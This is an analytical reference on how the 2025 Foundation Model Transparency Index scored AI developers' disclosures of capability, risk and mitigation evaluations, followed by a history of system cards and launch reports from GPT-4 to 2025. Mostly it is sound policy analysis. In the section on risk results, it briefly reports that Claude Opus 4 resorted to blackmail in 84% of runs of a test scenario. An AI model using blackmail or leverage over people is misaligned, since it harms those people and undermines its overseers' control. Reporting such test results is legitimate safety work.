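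The team also merged intentional harm, unintentional harm, trustworthiness and limitations into one subject, risks. This shortens the list of subjects and gives less weight to paperwork about harm, which EleutherAI had criticised. But it makes the score less informative, because a developer earns the point for risk results by testing most of the risks on a list it writes itself. IBM's list has seven entries, from explicit content to leaks of personal data, and does not name biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's list consists of biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Both companies earned the point, so the scores alone don't show that they tested for very different dangers.

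The train-test overlap indicator is new. Three of the index's authors had co-written a paper arguing that developers should report this overlap. The indicator covers only capability evaluations, so a developer doesn't have to measure it for risk tests.

The 2025 edition also changed the indicators on outside testing, dropping the two points for merely enabling outsiders to evaluate limitations and mitigations. It added indicators elsewhere on the list, including one on whether the developer states its policy on legal action against researchers who test its model in good faith. The new indicators concern the conditions for future testing, so they are not among the nine evaluation indicators.

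A developer with nothing to report can also earn four of the nine points. It can state that no outsider tested the model before release, that it has no contracts with risk evaluators, or that it does not mitigate risks in the way the indicator covers. This has much the same effect as the "not applicable" score that some companies requested in 2024. The drawback is that the number of evaluations can no longer be read from the number of points.

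### What the reproducibility and overlap scores mean

Only IBM and AI21 Labs received the point for reproducible capability results. IBM named a public software package that contains code and prompts for common benchmarks. AI21 Labs linked to no code, but the scorers accepted its statement, recorded in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, that it had run its six benchmarks "according to the official method provided by the benchmark creators".

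Anthropic similarly answered that it used standard benchmarks available online, and it got a zero. In Stanford CRFM's report on Claude 4, the scorers explain that Anthropic had not released its exact code and prompts. As an example, they cite Anthropic's launch announcement, which disclosed that the company had added instructions to the prompt in a test where the model acts as an airline or retail agent.

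An official method may come with its own code and prompts, so a developer that follows it exactly has little to add, while a developer that changes the prompt has to publish the change. This could justify treating AI21 Labs and Anthropic differently, but the scorers had no evidence beyond AI21 Labs's own statement that it followed the official methods, and they counted Anthropic's openness about its prompt against it. A developer that changed its prompts and did not disclose the change could have given the same answer as AI21 Labs. If the scorers had insisted on a link to code, as the rule seems to require, AI21 Labs would probably have lost the point, leaving IBM as the only company to earn it.

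No company earned the point for train-test overlap, but several had done some work on it:

- Writer told the team that it had measured the overlap by looking for sequences of words that appear in both the training data and the test. It named the public software it had used but gave no figures, as Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* shows.
- AI21 Labs said that it had removed the leading public benchmarks from its training data, but gave neither a method for measuring overlap nor a figure.
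- IBM said that it had not measured the overlap for its Granite 3 models and planned to publish it for Granite 4.
- OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nothing.

Writer's zero is the most surprising of these. If the company ran the measurement, it could have earned the point by reporting one percentage for each benchmark. Its answer suggests that the difficulty is not always technical, at least for a company that controls its own training data.

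### Risk results and mitigations

Four companies received the point for risk results, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. AI21 Labs's evidence was a link to a safety leaderboard, a public ranking of models, run by the firm Enkrypt AI. AI21 Labs disclosed elsewhere in its report that it had paid Enkrypt AI as a consultant. The scorers noted that the leaderboard covered most of the risks on AI21 Labs's list. They did not discuss whether the results had appeared by the day of release, as the indicator requires, or whether the consulting relationship mattered.

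The count of three companies for mitigations also overstates how many disclosed test results, since only two did. Wan and colleagues write that Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclose evaluations of how well their mitigations work, but IBM's report contains no such evaluation. IBM explained that it does not measure risk before applying mitigations, because the model cannot yet follow instructions at that stage and standard tests do not suit it. The scorers treated this as a statement that IBM does not mitigate risk in the way the indicator covers, and gave it the point.

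Writer gave a shorter version of the same answer and did not get the point. It wrote that it did not mitigate risk in this way, but the scorers had read elsewhere in its report that it trained the model to reduce risks. AI21 Labs lost the point because it cited results for an earlier version of its model. The scorers evidently did compare answers within a report and check which model a result belonged to, even if they were lenient with IBM.

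### Who tested the models from outside

Wan and colleagues publish counts for eight of the nine evaluation indicators. They omit the count for pre-deployment evaluation by outsiders, but it can be calculated from their other figures. The 13 developers earned a total of 21 points on the five indicators in the risk section. Nine developers listed their risks, four published results, one made its results reproducible and five disclosed their contracted evaluators, for a total of 19 points. The remaining two points are for pre-deployment evaluation, and the company reports show that IBM and Writer earned them.

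Neither company earned the point by stating that no outsider had tested its model. Stanford CRFM's report shows that IBM named two firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, which it pays to look for ways to make some of its models misbehave before release. IBM also gave free early access to two organisations that run leaderboards, Salesforce and LMSYS. They send their results to IBM privately, and IBM can choose not to have them published, so the leaderboard scores the public sees may be a favourable selection.

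Writer named only the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard as its tester, which ranks models on how well they use software tools. It said that no payment was involved and that the leaderboard controlled publication of the results. Stanford CRFM's report prints this answer next to the index team's sample answer, which is almost identical except for the tester's name. Skill with software tools is a capability, so it is hard to see why the answer earned a point for risk evaluation. On the next indicator, the same scorers wrote that it was unclear what risks the leaderboard evaluates.

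Other companies disclosed more relevant tests but did not get the point. AI21 Labs named two firms that it had paid to test its models, but did not say who controlled the results. OpenAI named several outside testers of o3, including American and British government institutes, but left out the terms and payments. These details matter because a tester who needs the developer's permission to publish is less independent. But the index gives a single point for names, terms and payments together, so a company that names five testers and omits the other details scores zero, as does a company that names none.

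The indicator on contracted risk evaluators makes up for some of this. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point, while Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI did not. It is easier to earn than the other point on outside testers because developers do not have to disclose terms or payments. It also covers contractors who are not independent of the developer and tests done after release, so it is weak evidence that anyone independent examined the model before release.

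### The nine indicators added together

The index has no subtotal for evaluations. The figures below are this reference's own sums of the counts for the nine indicators. With 13 developers, 9 × 13 = 117 points were available.

| Kind of disclosure | Indicators | Points earned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results (capabilities, risks, mitigations) | 3 | 19 of 39 | 49% |
| Reproducibility and train-test overlap | 4 | 3 of 52 | 6% |
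| Outside evaluators | 2 | 7 of 26 | 27% |
| All nine | 9 | 29 of 117 | 25% |

Capability results account for 12 of the 29 points developers earned. On the other eight indicators, they earned 17 of 104 possible points, or 16%. For reproducibility, IBM and AI21 Labs earned three points between them, and the other 11 developers earned none.

Four of the 29 points are doubtful for the reasons above: AI21 Labs's points for reproducibility and risk results, IBM's for the effect of its mitigations, and Writer's for pre-deployment evaluation. Removing them would lower the total to 25, or 21%, while a more generous rule on outside testers would raise it. So the exact percentage means little, but no plausible rescoring of these cases would close the gap between results and reproducibility.

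The same calculation for each developer shows how little the overall score reveals about evaluations:

| Developer | Overall score (of 100) | Evaluation points (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 7 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 |
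| xAI | 14 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |

Writer's overall score is twice OpenAI's, but Writer earned half as many points for evaluations. It earned every available point on subjects such as computing power and usage data, where OpenAI earned almost none. Google scored six points more than OpenAI overall but earned far fewer for what it published about its tests. In several cases, the overall ranking would mislead a customer who wanted to know which company documents its evaluations best.

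Releasing a model openly made little difference to evaluation disclosure either. The five developers that let anyone download their flagship model (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) earned 14 of 45 evaluation points, or 31%, against 21% for the others. Without IBM, the open developers' share falls to 19%. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned one point each, for disclosing capability results.

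### Settings that no indicator covers

None of the nine indicators directly covers how many times the developer ran a test, how uncertain the result is, which tools the model could use, or what sampling settings applied. (Sampling settings control how random a model's word choices are, so they can change its answers from one run to the next.) Two indicators elsewhere on the list cover related details, but only for the product that customers use. One covers the product's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The other covers the agent protocols that the product supports, which are standards for connecting a model to other software. A developer can satisfy both without disclosing anything about its tests.

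The reproducibility indicators partly fill the gap, since code that repeats a test normally fixes the settings. But they are all-or-nothing, so a developer that describes its settings thoroughly but releases no code earns no more than one that reports only a percentage. For instance, Stanford CRFM records that OpenAI specified that o3's 71% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was a score for single attempts. OpenAI would have earned the same point for capability results without that detail.

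The most serious omission is a measure of uncertainty, because readers may not be able to work it out even from released code. The rules require "precise quantifications" of the model's behaviour, but scorers accepted figures without a margin of error. IBM reported its risk results as seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87. Without knowing the number of prompts in each category or the variation between runs, a reader can't tell whether the model is really worse at protecting personal data (0.81) than at avoiding deception (0.87). Requiring a margin of error would add little work for developers, since they could usually calculate one from results they already have.

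### Why capability results are more common

Wan and colleagues attribute the gap between capability and risk results to companies' incentives. Good capability results help sell a model, while risk results might expose the company to liability and make customers harmed by the model more likely to sue.

The evidence for the commercial motive is fairly strong. Nearly every company published capability results, and in both earlier editions developers scored far higher on capabilities than on risks or mitigations. The motive would also explain the lack of code and train-test overlap figures, since a high benchmark score attracts buyers whether or not anyone can reproduce it, and disclosing a large overlap would make the score less impressive.

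There is less evidence on liability. Wan and colleagues cite no lawsuit over a published risk result and no company that gave liability as its reason for withholding one. Some developers mentioned legal exposure in 2024, but not specifically about risk tests. The reasons Wan and colleagues quote from 2025 are mostly commercial. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators, while Google mentioned trade secrets, reverse engineering and the danger of someone tampering with its training data.

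The scoring rules also explain part of the gap. Developers could earn the capability point with an incomplete evaluation of a few capabilities, but the point for risk results required them to cover most of the risks on their own list. A company that had tested two of its seven risks would get a zero. Some of the nine companies without that point may therefore have published some risk results.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published risk results, though they sell to consumers as well as businesses. If fear of lawsuits were decisive, the companies with the most users would presumably be the most reluctant to publish. Both companies have public policies of testing new models for severe dangers, which may have mattered more than the legal risk. Google has such a policy too but did not earn the point, so a policy alone isn't enough.

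Wan and colleagues argue that companies selling mainly to businesses have a reason to publish risk evaluations because their customers want assurances. Of the four such companies in the index, AI21 Labs and IBM earned the point for risk results, and Amazon and Writer did not. Writer told the team that it would give customers who signed a confidentiality agreement a technical report describing the risks it had evaluated. Sharing the report privately lets the company reassure its customers without disclosing it to the public or a future plaintiff. Demand from business customers may therefore produce better evaluation reports without making them public.

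### The next edition

At the end of July 2026, Bommasani and colleagues' website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Wan and colleagues expect the 2026 edition to show more openness about training data, because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data. They make no such prediction for evaluations. The Act requires little public disclosure from model developers, and its accompanying code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation they prepare for regulators.

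## How OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM were scored in 2025

The index team published a scored report for each of the 13 companies. For every indicator, each report gives the company's answer, any supporting passages, the score, the scorers' reason, the full rule and a sample answer that would earn the point. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers with long system cards, while IBM came first overall with a small model that anyone can download. The scorers assessed o3, Claude 4 and Granite 3.3, which are now old models, but the reports still show how the scorers applied the rules.

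The index team drafted Anthropic's report itself and then let the company comment on it. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* therefore contains both passages from Anthropic's documents and the company's arguments against some of the indicators.

| Indicator | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude 4 | IBM Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capability reproducibility | 0 | 0 | 1 |
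| Train-test overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk reproducibility | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pre-deployment evaluation by outsiders | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contracted risk evaluators | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of mitigations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigation reproducibility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic earned the same evaluation points. Wan and colleagues found only two indicators in the whole index on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not, and neither concerns evaluations. Anthropic's 11-point lead in the overall score therefore comes entirely from other subjects, such as how people use its model.

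### What counts as a capability result

OpenAI's best-known figure for o3 was 71% on SWE-bench Verified. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company's answer attributes this score to o3, but the supporting passage from the system card attributes it to a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse dangerous requests and was not available to customers. Refusal training may make little difference to ordinary coding tasks, but the report gives no SWE-bench score for the released model. The scorers awarded the point without commenting on the version, because the rule does not require developers to test the model they sell.

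OpenAI also submitted an average accuracy of 0.888 on a general knowledge test in 13 languages, and reported that a monitor for requests about biological weapons caught 98.7% of the dangerous requests in a test. The monitor's result measures a safeguard rather than a capability. OpenAI did not need to disclose the number of misses to earn the point, but the system card mentions four, which implies that the test had about 300 cases (4 ÷ 0.013). If those cases were a random sample of dangerous requests, the monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4% and 3.3%.

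Anthropic reported 72.5% on SWE-bench and 43.2% on Terminal-bench, which tests command-line work. It scored the point but objected to the rule, which requires "precise quantifications" of the capabilities listed under the previous indicator. Developers may list only capabilities they deliberately trained for after the model's initial training. Anthropic wrote that it was "not clear how we are supposed to delineate" between capabilities it had optimised for and others. It added that it had clearly disclosed standard benchmark results in its launch announcement.

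The objection seems fair, because a general-purpose model gets better at many things during training, and a developer can't always tell which improvements it was aiming for. In practice the scorers didn't enforce the link, since Anthropic and OpenAI both earned the point for results without earning the one for the list. Still, because the rule was unclear, they missed the point for the list, which IBM earned by naming five items: instruction following, reasoning, code, math and safety.

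IBM then gave 12 benchmark scores, at least two of which are hard to interpret. One is 8.12 on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with two papers of 15 questions each. A single run of the 30 questions could give 6.7% or 10% but nothing in between, so IBM presumably averaged several runs, but it doesn't disclose how many. The other is 8.15 on AttaQ, a set of hostile prompts that IBM itself published. Elsewhere in the same report, IBM's AttaQ scores lie between 0.81 and 0.87. The 8.15 may be a typing error, use another scale, or belong to another version of the model. The scorers raised neither problem, which suggests they took "precise quantifications" to mean little more than numbers.

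### Code and prompts

OpenAI missed both the capability point and the risk point because its open-source evaluation code did not cover every test in the system card. The scorers did not dispute that anyone could use the code to reproduce the public benchmark results OpenAI reported for o3.

Anthropic had relied on standard benchmarks. The scorers objected to the instructions it added to the customer-service test, and they also cited its result on the 2025 AIME. They wrote that the AIME's problems may be public, but it is a competition for people, not a benchmark for models. Each developer therefore has to decide how to present the problems to a model, and Anthropic had not published how it did so, which is a good reason to withhold the point.

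But IBM had also reported an AIME score. Stanford CRFM shows that IBM named EleutherAI's lm-eval, a public software package, only as an example of what outsiders could use. IBM did not match its 12 benchmarks to tests in that package, and the scorers did not mention trying to rerun any of the benchmarks. The rule does not require the developer's own code, but without knowing the number of AIME runs, an outsider who got 6.7% could not tell whether that contradicted IBM's 8.12%.

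For risk evaluations, Anthropic described both public and private tests and named three public ones: a benchmark of social bias, a biology benchmark and a set of challenges from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. It kept other tests private because they contained dangerous information and it did not want them in training data. IBM earned its point by linking to the AttaQ prompts, which come with a short piece of code for running them.

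### Train-test overlap

The short sample answer for this indicator names a method for finding matching sequences of words and gives one percentage for each of four benchmarks, such as 1.6% for a coding test. None of the three companies gave a comparable answer. IBM had put off the measurement until Granite 4, but it at least named a method, similar to the one used for Tulu 3, an openly documented model.

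Under the overlap rule, IBM got no credit for saying that it had no figure, although at least 14 of its 95 points came from statements that it did not do something or did not have the information. For instance, it earned several points by explaining that it had no access to data on how customers used its models. The overlap rule probably should not give credit for such statements, because a developer should not earn points for leaving out a basic check on its results. Still, readers can infer from IBM's answer that it is not withholding a figure, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic may have measured the overlap without disclosing it.

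The companies also differ in a practical way that the zero doesn't reflect. IBM lists the datasets it used to train Granite and where to find the public ones, so an outsider could search at least those for test questions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to try this.

### Dozens of risk results, or seven

Anthropic's answer on risk results is by far the longest of the three. It includes refusal rates for dangerous requests, scores for social bias, results of attacks on a model that operates a computer, and a trial of how much the model helps people plan to acquire biological weapons. It also includes some embarrassing results, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in 84% of runs of one test scenario. The answer often gives the number of tasks too, such as 22 of 39 solved on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. From that, a reader can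 calculate a 95% interval of about 41% to 72%, so the test gives only a rough idea of the model's skill.

IBM reported seven AttaQ scores, one for each risk on its list, and also received one point. The scores were for Granite 3.0, although the flagship model was Granite 3.3 and IBM had released two updates in between. AI21 Labs had lost its point for mitigations because its results came from an earlier version. IBM kept its point for risk results, and the scorers did not mention the version when they explained why.

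The indicator required results on the three severe risks that OpenAI had listed, but OpenAI's answer was mainly about other subjects, including harassing or violent content, hallucination (when a model makes things up) and bias. The supporting passage describes when OpenAI ran its tests and contains no results. The scorers still found quantitative results for each of the three risks, presumably in the system card itself. This was generous but sensible, since the index is supposed to measure what companies have published rather than how well they answer its questions.

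A related indicator covers risk thresholds, the results that would lead a developer to delay a release or add safeguards. All three companies earned this point. OpenAI and Anthropic describe dangerous levels of capability in words, and OpenAI adds that its decisions reflect "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. IBM sets a numerical threshold, an average of at least 0.8 across the seven AttaQ categories, which outsiders can check because the prompts are public. However, this is a weak safeguard because a model can pass with a low score in one category. Granite 3.0 averaged about 0.85, and it would still have passed if its score for protecting personal data had been 0.47 instead of 0.81 and its other six scores had stayed the same.

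IBM earned four points for disclosures based on AttaQ, a set of prompts it wrote and used to test its own model. AttaQ's seven categories supplied the list of risks, the results, the reproducible test and the release threshold. Because the index counts disclosures, the score cannot reflect that all four depend on the same prompts, or that IBM wrote them.

### One passage, three different decisions

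OpenAI named five outside testers of o3. METR tested how well the model could act on its own, Apollo Research looked for deception, and Pattern Labs set it cybersecurity challenges. The US AI Safety Institute tested cyber and biological capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute tested cyber, biological, chemical and autonomous capabilities, along with an early version of the safeguards. Some testers received early versions of the model as well as the final candidates for launch.

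OpenAI submitted essentially the same passage about these testers for three indicators, and the scorers treated it differently each time:

| Indicator | Score | Scorers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Special access to the model | 0 | Unclear whether the list of organisations is complete |
| Pre-deployment evaluation by outsiders | 0 | No terms or payments |
| Contracted risk evaluators | 1 | Two contracted parties disclosed |

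The decision on pre-deployment evaluation follows from the rule. The decisions on access and contracted evaluators are hard to reconcile, because the rule on contracted evaluators also requires figures for all of them. If the list was too uncertain to earn the point for access, it should have been too uncertain to earn the point for contracted evaluators. OpenAI's passage also doesn't describe the two government institutes as contractors.

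Anthropic got the same three scores. It named Apollo Research, the consulting firm Deloitte, both government institutes, the American nuclear security agency NNSA and Eleos AI Research, which looked into the model's possible welfare. It also gave fragments of the terms of engagement, saying that it had "contracted with" Apollo Research and that NNSA shared only general findings with it to protect nuclear secrets. The scorers gave a zero because Anthropic had not disclosed the terms themselves. On special access, Anthropic declined to say how many customers had early access and questioned what that number would show about how responsible it was.

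IBM earned the point for pre-deployment evaluation by stating that it had paid two firms and had no control over their results. But the firms send those results directly to IBM, and IBM's answer includes no findings. Under the next indicator, IBM explains that one of the firms, HiddenLayer, worked on Granite-vision, whereas the index scored the text model Granite 3.3. The other firm, Robust Intelligence, provides an automated tool, and IBM writes only that it tested "select Granite models", so it is possible that neither firm tested Granite 3.3. Anthropic scored zero despite providing more evidence, including a published finding from Deloitte's tests that Claude Sonnet 4 performed clearly below Claude Opus 4.

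The terms still matter, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have disclosed them in a few sentences. The rule even exempts terms covered by a confidentiality agreement if the developer names every tester.

### Before and after mitigations

The scorers were most lenient about the effect of mitigations. OpenAI compared helpful-only versions of o3 with the versions it planned to release, on questions about planning a biological attack and on simulated cyberattacks. One of the three mitigations it had listed was training the model to put OpenAI's instructions above those of app builders and users. The scorers noted that the comparison did not measure the effect of this training or isolate the effect of refusal training. They gave the point anyway because the comparison showed the combined effect of refusals and monitoring.

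Anthropic reported results with and without the stronger protections it had introduced for Claude Opus 4. With them, the model responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.27 points) of dangerous requests, and when Anthropic repeated the biology prompts, the protections blocked every harmful response. Anthropic's system card did not repeat what its safety policy already covered. When Anthropic challenged the scorers to name any risks they thought were missing, they named chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own but had some chemical mitigations. The scorers still gave it the point because they found that it had covered most of its mitigations.

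That rule does not use the word "majority", although the rule for risk results does. The rules for code and prompts require "all". An incomplete disclosure can therefore earn full credit or none, depending on the indicator. There is no obvious reason to give the point to a company that measures most of its mitigations but not to one that releases code for most of its tests.

Anthropic also called the indicator on reproducing mitigation tests "redundant", writing that it does not test mitigations separately but repeats its risk evaluations after adding them. The objection is largely right, because a developer that keeps its risk tests private will usually fail both indicators for the same reason. Reproducing a mitigation test differs only in that outsiders also need the model without its mitigations, as acknowledged in the notes to the earlier editions. The 2025 rule requires only code and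 prompts, so a company could earn the point for a test that nobody outside could run in full.

IBM received the point for the effect of mitigations by explaining why it did not measure risk before applying them, but the same explanation earned no point for reproducibility. According to the scorers, the rule for effects excuses a developer that does not mitigate risk "in this way", while the rule for reproducibility excuses only a developer that does not mitigate risk at all.

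### Whether a small, open model makes disclosure easier

Granite 3 comes in two sizes, the larger with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). IBM says it cost about $10 million to build. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the size or cost of their models, so an exact comparison is impossible, but those models were much more capable and raised more serious risks.

This probably made some points easier for IBM to earn, because its prompts about subjects like violence and substance abuse are much safer to publish than questions about biological weapons. IBM describes Granite as a family of small models for "lower-risk applications", although it does so to explain why it has no way to detect text the models write.

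Openness also helps anyone who wants to repeat a test. People who have downloaded Granite can keep the exact version that IBM tested indefinitely. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before it removes a fixed version of a model, and Anthropic promises at least six. Once a version is removed, even complete code and prompts are of little use to outsiders. The reproducibility rules do not cover how long a model will remain available.

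Size and openness don't fully explain the scores. Wan and colleagues divide the open developers into two groups, with IBM and AI21 Labs averaging 81 points overall and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging 30. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* attributes the company's high score to a decision to make transparency a guiding principle from the start. IBM has an interest in describing itself that way, but some of its answers support the claim. OpenAI could state who pays its outside testers for any model it sells, regardless of the model's size. Anthropic could publish its SWE-bench prompt without releasing the model or revealing anything dangerous.

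IBM was in a good position to measure train-test overlap because it had full access to its training data and was willing to describe it. But it had not measured the overlap by the time it released Granite 3.3, which is evidence that small, open models do not make disclosure easy.

### Reasons for withholding information

Companies' reasons for withholding information often apply to training data or computing power but not to evaluations:

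| Reason | Company | What it withheld | Evaluation details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and intellectual property | Anthropic | Training data, computing power, energy use, architecture, cost | No |
| Security | Anthropic | How its staff are organised | No |
| Contracts or customers' consent | IBM | Payment to one data supplier, government contracts | No |
| Danger of misuse | Anthropic | Private risk tests | Yes |
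| Keeping tests out of training data | Anthropic | Private risk tests | Yes |
| Not measured | IBM | Train-test overlap, risk before mitigations | Yes |
| No reason given | OpenAI and Anthropic | Train-test overlap, full terms for outside testers | Yes |

Anthropic's standard sentence about competitive advantage does not appear under any of the nine evaluation indicators. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI argued that rivals could copy their evaluation harnesses, though that might be a reason to withhold details, since a carefully designed harness can raise a model's score considerably. Competitive advantage would be a weak reason for withholding train-test overlap, because a percentage reveals very little about the contents of the training data.

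Anthropic's two reasons for keeping risk tests private are convincing, but they apply only to those tests. SWE-bench and the AIME are already public, so their questions can leak into training data whether or not Anthropic publishes its prompts. Neither company gave any reason for withholding the remaining code and prompts for the capability results that developers advertise most.

OpenAI rarely explained why it didn't disclose something. Most of its zeros are marked "Not disclosed", including those for overlap and for reproducing mitigation tests. Its position is therefore harder to assess than Anthropic's, because outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI considers the information dangerous, valuable or not worth collecting. The two companies still got the same scores on these indicators, because the scoring rules for them give no credit for an explanation.

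### Where 0 or 1 hides partial disclosure

Anthropic made its best argument about scoring under "basic model properties", an indicator unrelated to evaluations. It had disclosed what kinds of input and output Claude 4 handles but not the model's size or architecture, and it scored zero. Anthropic argued that it should get the point, or that the indicator "should be segmented out into its subcomponents".

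The same argument applies to three of the nine evaluation indicators. OpenAI scored zero on capability reproducibility although it published code for public benchmarks, and Anthropic scored zero on risk reproducibility although it named the public tests. Both companies scored zero on pre-deployment evaluation although they listed their testers. The index could keep its 0-or-1 scoring and split each of these indicators in two. For reproducibility, it could give one point for publishing code for public benchmarks and another for publishing code for the developer's own tests. For pre-deployment evaluation, it could give one point for naming the testers and another for disclosing their terms.

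The zeros for overlap are accurate because none of the three companies published a figure. Elsewhere, companies got the same score of 1 for different amounts or kinds of disclosure. Anthropic earned one point for publishing dozens of risk results, and IBM earned one for publishing seven. OpenAI also earned a point for measuring its mitigations, as IBM did for explaining why it hadn't measured its own.

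IBM's three-point lead would shrink to half a point if OpenAI and Anthropic got half a point on each of the three indicators where they disclosed part of what the rule required, and if IBM lost its point for the effect of mitigations. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have 5.5 points each and IBM 6.

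## What developers published at launch, 2023 to 2026

The FMTI's scorers work mainly from documents that developers write and publish themselves. Developers decide when to publish a system card, which tests to include and whether to correct it later, and no journal editor or referee has to approve it. In 2023 the main document was still a kind of research paper. By 2026 developers split the same information among system cards, launch posts and risk reports, and several had released a major model before its card was ready.

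### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) the same day. The report ran to 98 pages, according to Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI. It had the abstract, numbered figures and references of a research paper, but not the usual explanation of how to build what it described. OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety.

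OpenAI was much more open about GPT-4's evaluations. It listed results for 34 exams, including some poor ones. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam but below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. For each standard benchmark, OpenAI stated how many worked examples the prompt contained, such as five for the 86.4% on the general knowledge test MMLU and none for the 67.0% on the coding test HumanEval. It also disclosed that it had used the fully trained model for the exams and an earlier version for the benchmarks.

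OpenAI reported on train-test overlap for GPT-4. A minority of the exam questions were in the model's training data, so OpenAI scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result, with figures for each exam in an appendix. It dropped one benchmark, BIG-bench, after finding that the training data included parts of it. It also disclosed that it had deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the training set for a school mathematics benchmark, on which the model then scored 92.0%. Two years later, OpenAI gave the FMTI's scorers no information about overlap for o3.

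OpenAI gave less detail about its results on risk, which it put in a system card at the back of the report. Scorers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index later found most of OpenAI's tests of harm too vague to earn a point.

### Cards, posts and promises

After GPT-4, system cards became separate documents, and developers often published capability results elsewhere. Anthropic published five system cards in 2025 without a section on capabilities because it gave those results in its launch posts. It brought them back into the card for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains. Google publishes a short model card for each model and a longer technical report for each model family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares the technical reports to academic papers. Readers may therefore need several documents with different dates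 to get a full account of a model's tests.

By 2025 the companies had also made promises about these documents. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other developers agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations, dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them, and the results of adversarial testing. A voluntary G7 code followed in October 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to disclose how they assess risks and whether outsiders take part, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, describes these commitments. xAI did not publicly join the White House agreement but signed up in Seoul.

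### Four launches in 2025

| Model | Launch | First report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April, 22 days later | The model was a preview and a fuller report would follow |
| Llama 4 | 5 April | Short card at launch | No delay to explain |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August, 42 days later | No reply to Fortune's questions |

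**Gemini 2.5 Pro.** In Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which has seven pages after the cover, two weeks later.

Google's card describes the settings of its capability tests fairly well. Google named the exact model version, used default sampling settings, and averaged several runs on the smaller benchmarks. It described its scores as single attempts unless it indicated otherwise. For SWE-bench Verified, however, it said that its software draws several attempts and has the model judge them, so the 63.8% is not a single-attempt score in the usual sense.

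The card has much less on safety. Google reported only changes from an older model, such as a fall of 3.6 percentage points in violations of its content rules in text. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether violations fell from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. Google said it had tested for severe dangers but gave no results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suspected that Google either hadn't finished its tests or had decided to hold back the results until the full release.

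By 9 May, Google DeepMind had added those results to the card. In one set of simulated cyberattacks, the March version of the model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. The model reached an internal alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the level it considers dangerous. Google planned more frequent tests in response. This was the most important safety finding about the model, and the card published three weeks after launch did not include it.

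The update also changed old results. For the same March version, the reported safety improvement rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points for text and fell from 4.2 to 0.8 points for images. Google said it had recalculated the figures with better tests and that they were not comparable with those in earlier cards. That is a good reason to revise them, but outsiders cannot check Google's explanation.

The dispute continued into August, when 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, which would rule out the defence that the model was only a preview. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers. It had not answered Fortune's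 question about the institute in April, so the public waited five months to learn who had tested the model.

**Llama 4.** Meta released Llama 4 with a model card about as short as Google's, and Kahn and Nolan report that safety researchers criticised it too. The larger dispute concerned LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement gave its Maverick model a rating of 1417, enough for second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating came from an experimental chat version. This version, which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release, was different from the Maverick model that people could download.

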